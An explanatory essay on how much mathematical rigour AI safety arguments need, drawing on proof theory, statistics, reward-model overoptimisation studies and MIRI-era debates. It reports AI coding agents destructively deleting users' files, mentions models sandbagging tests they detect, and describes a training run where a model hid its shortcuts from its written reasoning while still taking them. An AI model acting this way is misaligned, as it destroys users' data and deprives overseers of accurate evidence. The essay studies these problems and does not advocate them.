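# Mathematical rigour and informal argument in AI safety

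## What counts as rigour, and how mathematicians, physicists and philosophers argue

Rigour means stating claims exactly and taking only steps that others can check. Mathematicians ask for proofs, physicists for measurements and estimates with known errors, and philosophers for distinctions that hold up against counterexamples. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, borrows from all three fields, and its researchers disagree about which standard their arguments should meet. Some hold that arguments about very capable systems need mathematical precision. Others reply that an exact theorem about a simplified model can add nothing to our understanding of the real system.

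Part of the difficulty lies in the systems themselves, since most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula with millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the formula on examples, scores the output and adjusts the parameters slightly in whatever direction improves the score. Engineers write the training program and choose the general shape of the formula, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network will answer. Timothy Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a neural network is itself mathematics and code, whereas an engineer's model of a bridge only approximates the bridge. One could in principle work out everything the network will do. But reading the parameters gives an engineer little idea of how it will behave on an input nobody has tried, because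 the formula nests so many functions inside one another and the quantities it computes along the way match human concepts so poorly.

### The terms

A *safety claim* is a statement that an AI system will or will not behave in some harmful way under stated conditions. In a *formal argument* for such a claim, every term has an exact definition and every step follows by stated rules. An *informal argument* uses ordinary language and relies partly on the reader's judgement and background knowledge.

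A *heuristic argument* is quantitative but rests on a plausible, unproved assumption. Suppose an assistant picks the wrong file once in every 1,000 deletions, and a human reviewer, tested on planted mistakes, misses one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed loss in 100,000 deletions. This estimate is right only if the assistant's own mistakes are no harder to spot than the planted ones. If the file names that confuse the assistant always confuse the reviewer too, the true rate is one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher.

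A *proof* shows that a conclusion must hold if its assumptions do. The proofs mathematicians publish are prose mixed with symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof, by contrast, is a list of statements in an artificial language, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A *machine-checked proof* is a formal proof written in a language such as Lean and accepted by a small checking program. Many philosophers and some mathematicians hold that a published proof is good because, and only so far as, someone could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) call this the Standard View and argue against it in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*.

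### One claim, three treatments

The claim "this assistant never deletes files it was not asked to delete" is a simple, current example. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that does programming tasks on a user's computer, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a Windows feature called a junction, a folder entry that leads to a different folder elsewhere on the disk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case, in which the assistant treated the user's home directory as a temporary backup and wiped it.

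A mathematician begins by rewriting the claim. Let *x* stand for everything that can affect a run: the user's instruction, the contents of the disk, and any random numbers the assistant draws. Let *D(x)* be the set of files the assistant deletes in that run, and *A(x)* the set of files the user asked it to delete. The claim is then that *D(x)* is contained in *A(x)* for every *x*. One counterexample refutes it, but testing can't prove it, because nobody could run through all the possible disks and instructions. A proof has to work from the structure of the program, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network. It is much easier to prove something about a small conventional program that stands between the network and the disk and passes on a delete command only when the user has approved that file. Such a gatekeeper is well suited to formal verification, which means proving that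 a program meets an exact requirement on every allowed input. The theorem covers only the gatekeeper, so the assistant could still destroy a file by a route the gatekeeper doesn't check, such as overwriting it with blanks.

The physicist would estimate how often files are lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in twenty involves a delete command, and one such command in a thousand hits the wrong file. Then about one session in 20,000 ends in a loss. A failing disk might add one more loss in ten million sessions, and the physicist drops that term because it changes the answer by a fifth of one per cent. Measured rates can replace some of the guesses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists falling failure rates for successive models on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and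 0.8% for Mythos Preview. To get a rate for ordinary work, one must also measure how often such situations arise there. The method goes wrong when a dropped term turns out to be large. An estimate that left out junctions, as an obscure feature of one operating system, would have been far too low for the machine that lost 48,000 files.

A philosopher has reason to question the word "asked". If a user says "tidy up this project" and the assistant removes the old logs, it is unclear whether the user asked for that. If a user asks for the deletion of a folder that contains a junction, whether the request covers the files the junction points to depends on what the user knew and meant, and the user may never have considered it. Another user might ask for the removal of all drafts, forgetting that one is the only copy of a thesis. The assistant then does what it was asked to do, but the user still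 loses the thesis. An assistant that refuses every task also satisfies the claim. These counterexamples challenge the claim rather than any particular assistant. Until somebody decides such cases, the mathematician cannot define *A(x)* and the physicist cannot count failures.

Researchers who measure misbehaviour have to decide which cases count, and they do so by writing rubrics. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* started from an intuitive description of each bad behaviour and used an AI model to help turn it into structured criteria. It counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere and would then report a different rate for the same assistant.

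### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers settle the definition, run the assistant on *n* = 3,000 tasks and find no unrequested deletions. If each task has the same chance *p* of failure and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. For 3,000 tasks, 3/*n* is 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 1,000 failures on average in a million uses.

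Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers used it long before AI researchers did. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wanted every practising surgeon to know it. For example, thirty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly one in ten. Designers of AI tests now use the rule to choose how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that operate through network interfaces, calls for a few hundred runs in each test condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

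The 95% describes the method: had the failure rate been 0.1% or more, a clean run this long would have occurred at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the assistant is safe, which would also depend on what one believed before the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should move such a belief. If one hypothesis is that the failure rate is *p* and another is that it is half of *p*, then *n* clean trials multiply the odds of the first against the second by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1%, the 3,000 clean tasks in the example multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about four and a half. For *p* = 1 in 100,000, they raise those odds by only about 1.5%. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds if *p* is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. The same test can therefore give good evidence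 against a common fault but almost none against a rare one, and a developer can calculate which before running it.

All of this depends on assumptions that arithmetic cannot verify. The trials must be independent, and 3,000 runs of one prompt on one disk are much closer to a single trial. The tests must also resemble real use. Tests on a machine without junctions would have shown no failures and given no information about the accident that SC Media UK describes. Kaur adds that passing must reflect a general property of the model, and notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical bounds on what an AI agent can achieve in a limited number of attempts, similarly warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that an audit does not test, both in the modelling and about whether results transfer between settings.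 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search was when a report lists zero events. A tester who inspects only the project folder, for example, will not notice files missing from the rest of the disk.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians have the strictest standard of rigour of the three professions, but they disagree about its purpose. Jaffe and Quinn (1993) started the best-known dispute on the subject with *Theoretical mathematics*. They divided mathematical work into a speculative stage, in which people follow intuition and sketch reasons, and a rigorous stage, in which people correct the sketches and prove what survives. They called the speculative stage "theoretical", after theoretical physics, and argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the sciences, because it catches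 errors and the search for it often turns up unexpected facts. The comparison explains why physicists can be more casual about proof. Jaffe and Quinn recall that Richard Feynman was content to check a mathematical statement on a few well-chosen cases, and experiments will eventually test a physicist's derivation. Mathematicians who leave out the proof have no experiments to catch their errors, and neither do people who argue about AI systems that do not exist yet.

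Jaffe and Quinn gave examples of the harm that unproved claims can do in mathematics. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of inspired guesswork. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. When no proof had appeared two years later, Jaffe and two colleagues returned to the problem and eventually found two proofs, after which Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. Such claims also discourage later work, because few people will spend years filling in the details of a theorem that already carries someone else's name. Jaffe and Quinn proposed that speculative papers use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", ideally with a warning in the title, and that a major share of the credit be left to whoever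 supplies the proof. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* objected that a new category for speculative work was unnecessary because it already existed as applied mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said they were not telling physicists how to work, since methods that might be harmful in mathematics could be entirely right in physics.

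Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary examples included William Thurston's theorem on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, whose proof, they complained, he had never fully published. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, replied that the goal of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems are a means to that. He cited the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians were unhappy when Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought few of them doubted the result, but they wanted to know why it was true. He also thought that reliability comes mostly from people thinking critically about ideas, since readers are poor at checking a proof line by line but fairly good at sensing where an idea is weak. For example, experts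 came to trust Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

In that example, the experts judged the approach correctly but the manuscript too kindly. A referee found a serious gap in the proof, and Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. Thurston wanted proofs clear enough for their flaws to show, and he denied wanting weaker standards. He was also defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, which people who quote him tend to forget. Still, his point about understanding matters for safety claims because developers retrain and update their systems all the time. Someone who knows why a theorem held for last month's version can often see whether the reason still applies after an update; without that understanding, they have to start again.

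The mathematician Terence Tao treats rigour as a stage in mathematical education. Students begin with loose pictures, such as a derivative as the slope of a curve, then learn to distrust them and work from exact definitions. Mature mathematicians return to intuition, which their rigorous training has corrected. In *On requests for career advice* Tao writes that rigour should "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition", and that ideally every heuristic argument suggests its rigorous counterpart and vice versa. He recommends looking for a counterexample before trying to prove an ambitious claim and, if a proof comes too easily, checking whether the same method would also prove something known to be false. Both habits transfer well to safety arguments. A philosopher's commentary, *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), connects Tao's view with the logician Gottlob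 Frege, who built his formal language so that no presupposition could slip into a proof unnoticed. One example of such a presupposition is that deleting a folder affects only what is stored in that folder.

Thurston wrote that formal proofs were, for the time being, out of reach and mostly irrelevant, but they are no longer out of reach. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao now thinks AI is pretty good at producing proofs and at checking even very long ones. He sees the difficulty in the next stage, when people have to evaluate and explain a proof that may run to 100,000 lines. Mathematicians had the same complaint about the proof of the four-colour theorem, and they can now expect to have it often.

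Weatherall and Wolfson go further. They claim that a proof can have epistemic value without being formally correct, and can be formally correct without having epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and it has epistemic value if it is useful for what mathematicians are trying to do. A flawless proof may establish something trivial or cut off from the rest of mathematics, or may be impossible for any human to follow. They quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who says the main trouble in checking a proof is usually poor definitions, and that readers worry more about what the author means than about whether it is right.

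Their case against necessity is more qualified, because they do not expect anyone to find an accepted proof that no formal system could capture. But they show that no single system captures everything, that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the disputed proof, and that some failed proofs have been worth more than most successful ones. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 was full of errors, and one of them led to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. Russell's paradox wrecked Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic and set off decades of work on the foundations of mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn had cited Poincaré's paper as a warning, because the field then took fifteen or twenty years to get going. Both readings fit the history, though a discipline needs time to benefit from a fruitful mistake.

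Correctness matters more in safety than in mathematics. It is close to necessary, because an interesting but wrong proof is no help to someone relying on it to show that an assistant will leave their files alone. Correctness is still not sufficient, and Manin's remark applies here too, because a machine-checked proof that *D(x)* is contained in *A(x)* is only as good as the definition of *A(x)*.

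### Three kinds of rigour in AI

Nguyen offers terms for sorting these demands. *Conceptual rigour* is clarity about terms and assumptions, such as what "asked" covers. *Epistemic rigour* concerns whether a finding amounts to knowledge, which depends on whether others can reproduce it, whether it predicts new cases and whether anyone can explain it. *Operational rigour* is reliable performance against a defined standard, which engineers pursue through benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), monitoring and repair. A low failure rate on a deletion test is a matter of operational rigour, and a system can achieve it without anyone knowing why the remaining failures happen.

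Deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, has mostly operational rigour, which Nguyen regards as an accident of history. Earlier symbolic programs followed explicit rules that a person could trace, and classical statistical learning came with theorems about how well a model would do on new data. Deep learning gave up much of that and performed far better. One reason is that developers can optimise a system directly for the score that measures it, and so improve it without a theory of how it works, whereas a medical researcher cannot try thousands of failed treatments to find a good one. Adding data and computing power has also kept improving results, which leaves less reason to look for explanations. And each generation of models brings new abilities and new faults, so what theorists study keeps changing. Aircraft engineers also rely on tests, but a mature theory already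 constrains how their designs behave. In AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigour substitutes for prior understanding. He allows for exceptions, such as the scaling laws that predict how a network's training error falls as its size, data and computing power grow.

Nguyen expects the priorities to reverse for alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Developers can often make progress on capability, or what a system can do, by improving a score. But alignment also involves what a system must not do, including in conditions that no one has tested. Nguyen argues that people therefore need a reasoned account of which behaviours to rule out, and enough understanding of how networks acquire their objectives to anticipate a bad one before it shows up in use.

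## Two arguments that AI safety needs mathematical precision

Nguyen calls for a reasoned account of untested behaviour but does not say how exact it must be. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, two mathematicians who work on alignment, have argued that ordinary scientific estimates will not be enough. Garrabrant's reason is that building and running AI systems involves searching for extreme options, and that this search turns small errors into large ones. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can safely apply experimental results to new conditions without a theory that explains them.

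### A puzzle that an estimate can settle

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, starts with a puzzle about number bases. Base 5, for example, uses only the digits 0 to 4, and each place is worth five times the place to its right. Garrabrant asks for the smallest number above 1 whose digits are all 0s and 1s in every base from 2 up to *m*. For *m* = 2, 3 and 4 the answers are 2, 3 and 4. For *m* = 5 the answer jumps to 82,000, which is 10100000001010000 in base 2, 11011111001 in base 3, 110001100 in base 4 and 10111000 in base 5. In base 6 it is 1431344, so it does not work for *m* = 6, and Garrabrant knew of no number that does. According to a 2016 comment on *A258107* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, it is plausible that none exists, but nobody had proved it.

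A mathematician would therefore call the question open. Garrabrant's imaginary scientist quickly answers "no" by counting. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ numbers with *k* digits in base 6 that use only 0s and 1s, because the first digit must be 1 and the others can be either. Each of these numbers has at least *k* digits in base 5. If those digits behave like independent random draws from 0 to 4, which nobody has proved, each has a 2/5 chance of being a 0 or a 1. The expected number of these *k*-digit numbers that also use only 0s and 1s in base 5 is then less than 2ᵏ × (2/5)ᵏ = (4/5)ᵏ, and requiring the same in bases 3 and 4 would reduce it further.

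Garrabrant says a computer search had covered every number up to 2,000 digits. Summing (4/5)ᵏ over all greater lengths gives 5 × (4/5)²⁰⁰¹, which is less than 10⁻¹⁹³. OEIS's *A146025* records a much longer search for bases 2 to 5, up to nearly 20,000 decimal digits, and lists only 0, 1 and 82,000 as solutions. Garrabrant would rather stake the world on there being no solution for bases 2 to 6 than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

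The bet is good because the estimate is so extreme. A similar estimate for 82,000, the number that does exist, is much less extreme. There are 128 numbers with eight digits in base 5, all 0s and 1s, and on the same assumption about digits one would expect only about 0.026 of them to pass in bases 3 and 4 as well, yet 82,000 does. An event with a one-in-forty chance sometimes happens, but if one with a chance of one in 10¹⁹³ happened, the assumption about the digits would almost certainly be wrong.

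### What search does to a small error

Garrabrant would happily rely on this sort of reasoning to avert an asteroid or a plague. He argues that AI is different because it involves optimisation, which means searching through many options for one that scores very high on some target. Training does this by adjusting a network's parameters to raise a score, and a finished system does it when it compares plans and picks the best. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly such a process selects for extreme values of its target.

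His simplest example uses random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, or about once in 32,000 draws. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts values below −4.) But the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4. On average about 32 of the million do, and the chance that none does is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

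Suppose that, in a safety test, a value above 4 stands for a plan that scores very highly because it exploits a fault in the scoring. A tester who examines 3,000 plans at random has a 91% chance of seeing no such plan. The tester would then correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is of this kind. But that figure doesn't measure how often an assistant will choose such a plan. An assistant that compares a million plans and carries out the one with the highest score will choose one almost every time.

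In another of Garrabrant's examples, about errors in the target, a procedure draws *n* numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. This is always either the lowest or the highest draw. It is the lowest when the two add up to less than 0.998, which happens with probability ½ × 0.998ⁿ. If the target moves to 0.501, the probabilities of keeping the lowest and highest draws swap.

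| Numbers drawn | Chance that the lowest wins, target 0.499 | Chance that the lowest wins, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰ | almost exactly 100% |

With ten draws, it would take thousands of repetitions to tell which target was in use. With a million draws, the first target yields a number very close to 1 and the second a number very close to 0. A developer who found the two targets interchangeable under weak search would have no warning that they differ so much under stronger search.

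Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation calls for a mathematician's skills. He says scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The second skill usually adds little if one only wants to be approximately right, but he argues that under strong optimisation one may need to be exact even for that.

The example with two targets is as sensitive to small changes as such an example can be, though, because the targets lie on either side of the midpoint, where the two extremes almost tie. Moving a target from 0.300 to 0.302 would change almost nothing, since the highest draw would win nearly every time with either target. A small error in a target is dangerous when options that score almost equally well differ greatly in how good they really are, and whether they do depends on the AI system.

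### Measurements of over-optimisation

To train a language model to give answers people like, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. The reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly, so pushing its score too high can make the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

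Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, much as Garrabrant keeps the largest of a million draws. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

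With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly, reaching about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score for this method fitted the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. By this formula, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the formula was *d*(α − β ln *d*).

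The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, and correcting for the length of answers did not fix the overoptimization.

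These results support Garrabrant's claim that a proxy can work well on ordinary answers and fail under heavy selection. They give less support to his claim about precision, because the physicist's method was good enough for this system over this range. The gold score fell gradually, and a curve fitted to weaker optimisation predicted the fall without any proof about the reward model.

Gao and colleagues also show that some errors do little harm however hard one optimises, so the shape of the error matters as well as its size. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Then an answer whose proxy score is 6 points above average has, on average, a gold score only 3 points above average. More selection still gives better answers, so noise of this kind can't explain a falling gold score. The researchers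 attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise prone to very extreme values is also dangerous, because the top-scoring answer may owe its score almost entirely to a freak error and be no better than average.

The experiment also has limits that matter for stronger systems. The gold model was a neural network, so the results leave out any gap between what human labellers choose and what they really want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and warned that their formulas might then fail. Optimisation can also make the evidence that overseers depend on less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*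 (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

### Whether the search can reach the flaw

Some readers of *Optimization Amplifies* thought its opening puzzle supported the opposite conclusion. If no number works in bases 2 to 6, a superintelligent machine will not find one, however hard it searches. A rare flaw becomes common only if the search can reach it and exploiting it either raises the score or helps an opponent. Otherwise, a statement that is true for practical purposes is enough.

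The gatekeeper program that approves an assistant's delete commands shows the difference. An assistant trained to free up disk space would score higher by emptying files with a command that the gatekeeper doesn't check, so training could well lead it to use that command. The gatekeeper might also fail if a stray particle flipped a bit in the computer's memory, but the assistant's score doesn't depend on such accidents, so training doesn't tend to make them more frequent. An ordinary failure rate therefore describes the memory fault well but badly understates the danger from the unchecked command.

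Computer security experts already make this distinction. The *security mindset*, a phrase associated with the security expert Bruce Schneier, is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, whereas an ordinary engineer might ask how often it fails by itself. Random visitors to a website will probably never type a malformed request that gives them control of it, but an attacker will look for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI, where the system's own search may find flaws as an attacker's would. Some readers thought Garrabrant was explaining the same idea.

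But people in security seldom have proofs. As one critic of Garrabrant observed, almost the only useful thing anyone can prove secure is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses the key. Most other protection relies on the assumption that an attack would take too many resources, even though people in security demand far smaller chances of failure than most engineers do. A mathematician's attention to rare cases helps them find weaknesses even when they can't prove a system secure.

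Another reply is that people constantly optimise against one another and still keep each other in check without a deep theory of how minds work, so perhaps people and AI systems could maintain a similar balance as the systems improve. Defenders of Garrabrant answer that security against humans calls for the same care, but that people get by with less because one person's success at cheating or breaking in usually does limited damage. That answer depends on how much harm a single AI failure could do, which neither side can settle from the mathematics of search.

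### The price of a proof

Even if exactness would help, achieving it may take too long. A proof with one false step may guarantee nothing, whereas an estimate with a small error is usually still close to the truth. Repairing the proof can also be slow, as it was with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One critic imagined that checking all the necessary proofs might take a hundred of the best minds a hundred years. Meanwhile, other developers would build powerful systems by faster methods, and the finished proof would apply to a system that nobody was using.

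A case from the blockchain industry suggests that customers may not pay for rigour. Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle money, grew quickly and suffered security failures that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that split off from it built Cardano, a rival designed to suit formal verification and so make such failures less likely. Cardano did not displace Ethereum, though Ethereum had the advantage of arriving first.

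AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. It has helped less with finding the right theorem to prove, which critics suggested early on may be harder than proving it. Not everyone thinks high confidence requires a proof. One participant in these debates would have been comfortable switching on an AI system that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true, even without a proof of the conjecture. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians had very strong numerical and heuristic reasons to believe it. The hard part would be showing that the system's safety depended on nothing else.

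### Understanding a rocket

Much of this criticism assumes that the mathematics is meant to certify a finished system as safe. Garrabrant rejects that purpose in the notes to his essay, where he calls certainty "an impossibly high standard". He wants a deep formal understanding of how such systems work, like the kind engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He also says that AI safety needs scientists and has much to gain from experiments.

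Yudkowsky made the same case through a fictional dialogue about a world where people have learned to build rockets by trial and error but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One group of researchers works on questions that seem useless, such as how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Their critics want them to work on real rockets and suggest pointing the nose at the Moon to reach it. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* explains MIRI's research with a similar comparison. It separates building a powerful rocket that does not explode from making it arrive at the intended place, and likens alignment to the second.

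In the rocket comparison, theory mainly helps people understand what they are doing, and a proof that a particular rocket will arrive is a bonus. Nate Soares, who led MIRI for several years, gave an example of an early mistake that such understanding might prevent. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. Programs that miss the zero continue into memory they should not access, and this small decision was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI system to be free of bugs or proved safe. Yudkowsky has likewise written that he would accept any method that gave humanity a good chance of survival.

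This defence answers the charge of perfectionism, but it also brings the argument much closer to physics. Rocket engineers can ignore gravitational waves because they know the effect on a flight is far too small to matter. Having good reasons for what you leave out is an excellent standard for a physicist, but mathematicians need more than that. A claim about all continuous functions is false if it fails for even the Weierstrass function, a continuous curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. Garrabrant's argument gives alignment researchers reason to be very careful about what they leave out when a system is searching hard, but it doesn't show that they need a mathematician's exactness everywhere.

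The comparison is also an illustration, so it can't show that people understand AI as poorly as the dialogue's characters understand orbits. *an extended rocket alignment analogy* agrees that Newtonian mechanics would be very useful for planning a first trip to the Moon, but points out that the trip posed many other problems, a lot of them at least as hard. A commenter in *the rocket alignment problem part 2* objects that nothing has ever had to be perfect the first time, and that cases where people chose iteration over perfection are no evidence that AI will be an exception.

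Some critics reply that if the danger lies in having only one attempt, researchers should work on getting more attempts. They could test systems early, release them gradually and correct the faults that appear. They might also pause training before a system becomes dangerous and adjust its goals using the concepts it has already learned. One such critic thought MIRI had reason to change its plans because capable language models kept arriving and people could survive their failures. Yudkowsky has since said that too little time is left for MIRI's kind of foundational research to have much effect.

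However, he does not think more attempts on weak systems would solve the problem. He accepts that people could work out alignment with unlimited tries, but they would get no further try after a failure by a system able to kill everyone, and he expects some faults to appear only in systems that powerful. The disagreement is partly about whether dangerous faults will first show up in milder forms, and partly about how much anyone can infer about a strong system from a weak one. Kosoy's argument concerns the second question.

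### Sandwiches and extrapolation

Kosoy developed her argument after debating with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, whether AI safety needs mathematical theory or whether experiments and informal reasoning are enough. When Shah asked what she thought did not require a mathematical theory, she gave the example of making a sandwich. She thought experiments in AI safety were important but insufficient. She wrote that "without theory you cannot extrapolate", meaning that researchers need theory to know what they can safely infer from experiments.

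Shah based an objection on the joke. The ingredients that morning were presumably arranged a little differently from any she had seen before, but she had still managed to extrapolate from earlier sandwiches. He saw no difference in kind between that and the extrapolation in qualitative arguments about AI risk, so he wanted to know why she trusted one and not the other.

Destructive actions fell steeply across three Claude models, but the cause can't be determined from three failure rates alone, and whether the next model does better still depends on that cause. The trend may well continue if the models became better at understanding what users want, but if they became better at recognising a test, it may continue on the test and reverse in use. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of how training changes a model.

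Kosoy's answer to Shah begins with how people make predictions. They observe the world, build models that could explain what they saw, judge how probable each model is, and use the likely ones to predict something new. The brain can do this without mathematics, but part of the reasoning is unconscious and people cannot put it into words. Mathematics makes some of that reasoning explicit. Kosoy thinks it can do so because its terms are precise and because people developed it deliberately to answer questions that do not depend on social context, whereas ordinary language developed partly to serve complicated social games.

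She draws several advantages from these properties. Other people can examine a mathematical argument and build on it without sharing its author's intuitions. By examining it, the author may also notice a bias that would otherwise stay hidden. Mathematics also gives a better sense of which explanations are simple. People spent thousands of years explaining storms and diseases by the wishes of humanlike beings, which seemed simple because human brains are good at thinking about people. In mathematical terms, such a being is a much more complicated hypothesis than a few equations. Someone who starts with better judgements about simplicity needs less evidence to reach the truth, which is valuable when evidence is dangerous to collect.

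Mathematics can also produce exact numbers and be run on computers. Kosoy is unsure how much numerical precision will matter for alignment, because she expects most of the relevant quantities to be known only to within an order of magnitude. Her case for theory is therefore compatible with rough predictions.

She then lists three ways in which making a sandwich differs from studying AI risk. First, making a sandwich resembles tasks that people have always had to do, so their natural judgement suits it and almost anyone could learn it quickly, whereas the study of AI risk requires knowledge that took generations to build. Second, what counts as a good sandwich depends on human tastes, and human intuition is the best guide to those. The study of AI risk is about what kinds of intelligent agent are possible, which Kosoy thinks has little to do with human tastes, although researchers disagree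 about whether intelligence has an exact definition. Third, a bad sandwich does very little harm, so cooks can try again, but mistakes with powerful AI systems could be too harmful to learn from.

Kosoy acknowledges that deep learning fits only part of this pattern. It is very different from anything in humanity's past and does not depend on human tastes, yet it succeeded with modest use of theory because engineers could run experiments cheaply and learn from the failures. Her answer therefore depends heavily on how much damage errors do, and her disagreement with Shah depends again on how many attempts people will get.

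A working mathematician objected that Kosoy's picture of mathematics did not match the experience of doing it. Research mathematicians spend most of their effort on problems they do not know how to solve, and their thinking while they do is vague and intuitive. Colleagues can work out a complicated argument in conversation without writing a symbol. Their statements depend on context and background assumptions, and they do misunderstand each other's definitions. On this view, the clean reasoning Kosoy describes belongs to routine calculation, such as getting from 2*x* = 4 to *x* = 2.

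Kosoy had acknowledged that mathematicians use intuition to choose problems and find proofs, and claimed only that the finished product is transparent. Her side of the discussion added that people agree on whether a proof is valid far more easily than on whether an informal argument is, to the point that computers can check proofs. That is a fair reply about inference, but even a machine-checked proof depends on definitions and assumptions, which mathematicians choose at the intuitive stage. Two researchers who agree on every line of a theorem about AI agents may still disagree about whether a language model fits the theorem's definition of an agent.

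Other readers doubted that the success of mathematics in physics would carry over. Kosoy had started from the physicist Eugene Wigner's view that the usefulness of mathematics in natural science is close to miraculous. But mathematics has done much less for biology, and a trained neural network may be more like an organism than a planet. Wigner may have had mainly differential equations in mind, though, and the mathematics of computation may suit organisms and networks better. The historical evidence is also mixed. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of probability, but Alan Turing and others worked out the theory of computation before anyone built a modern computer.

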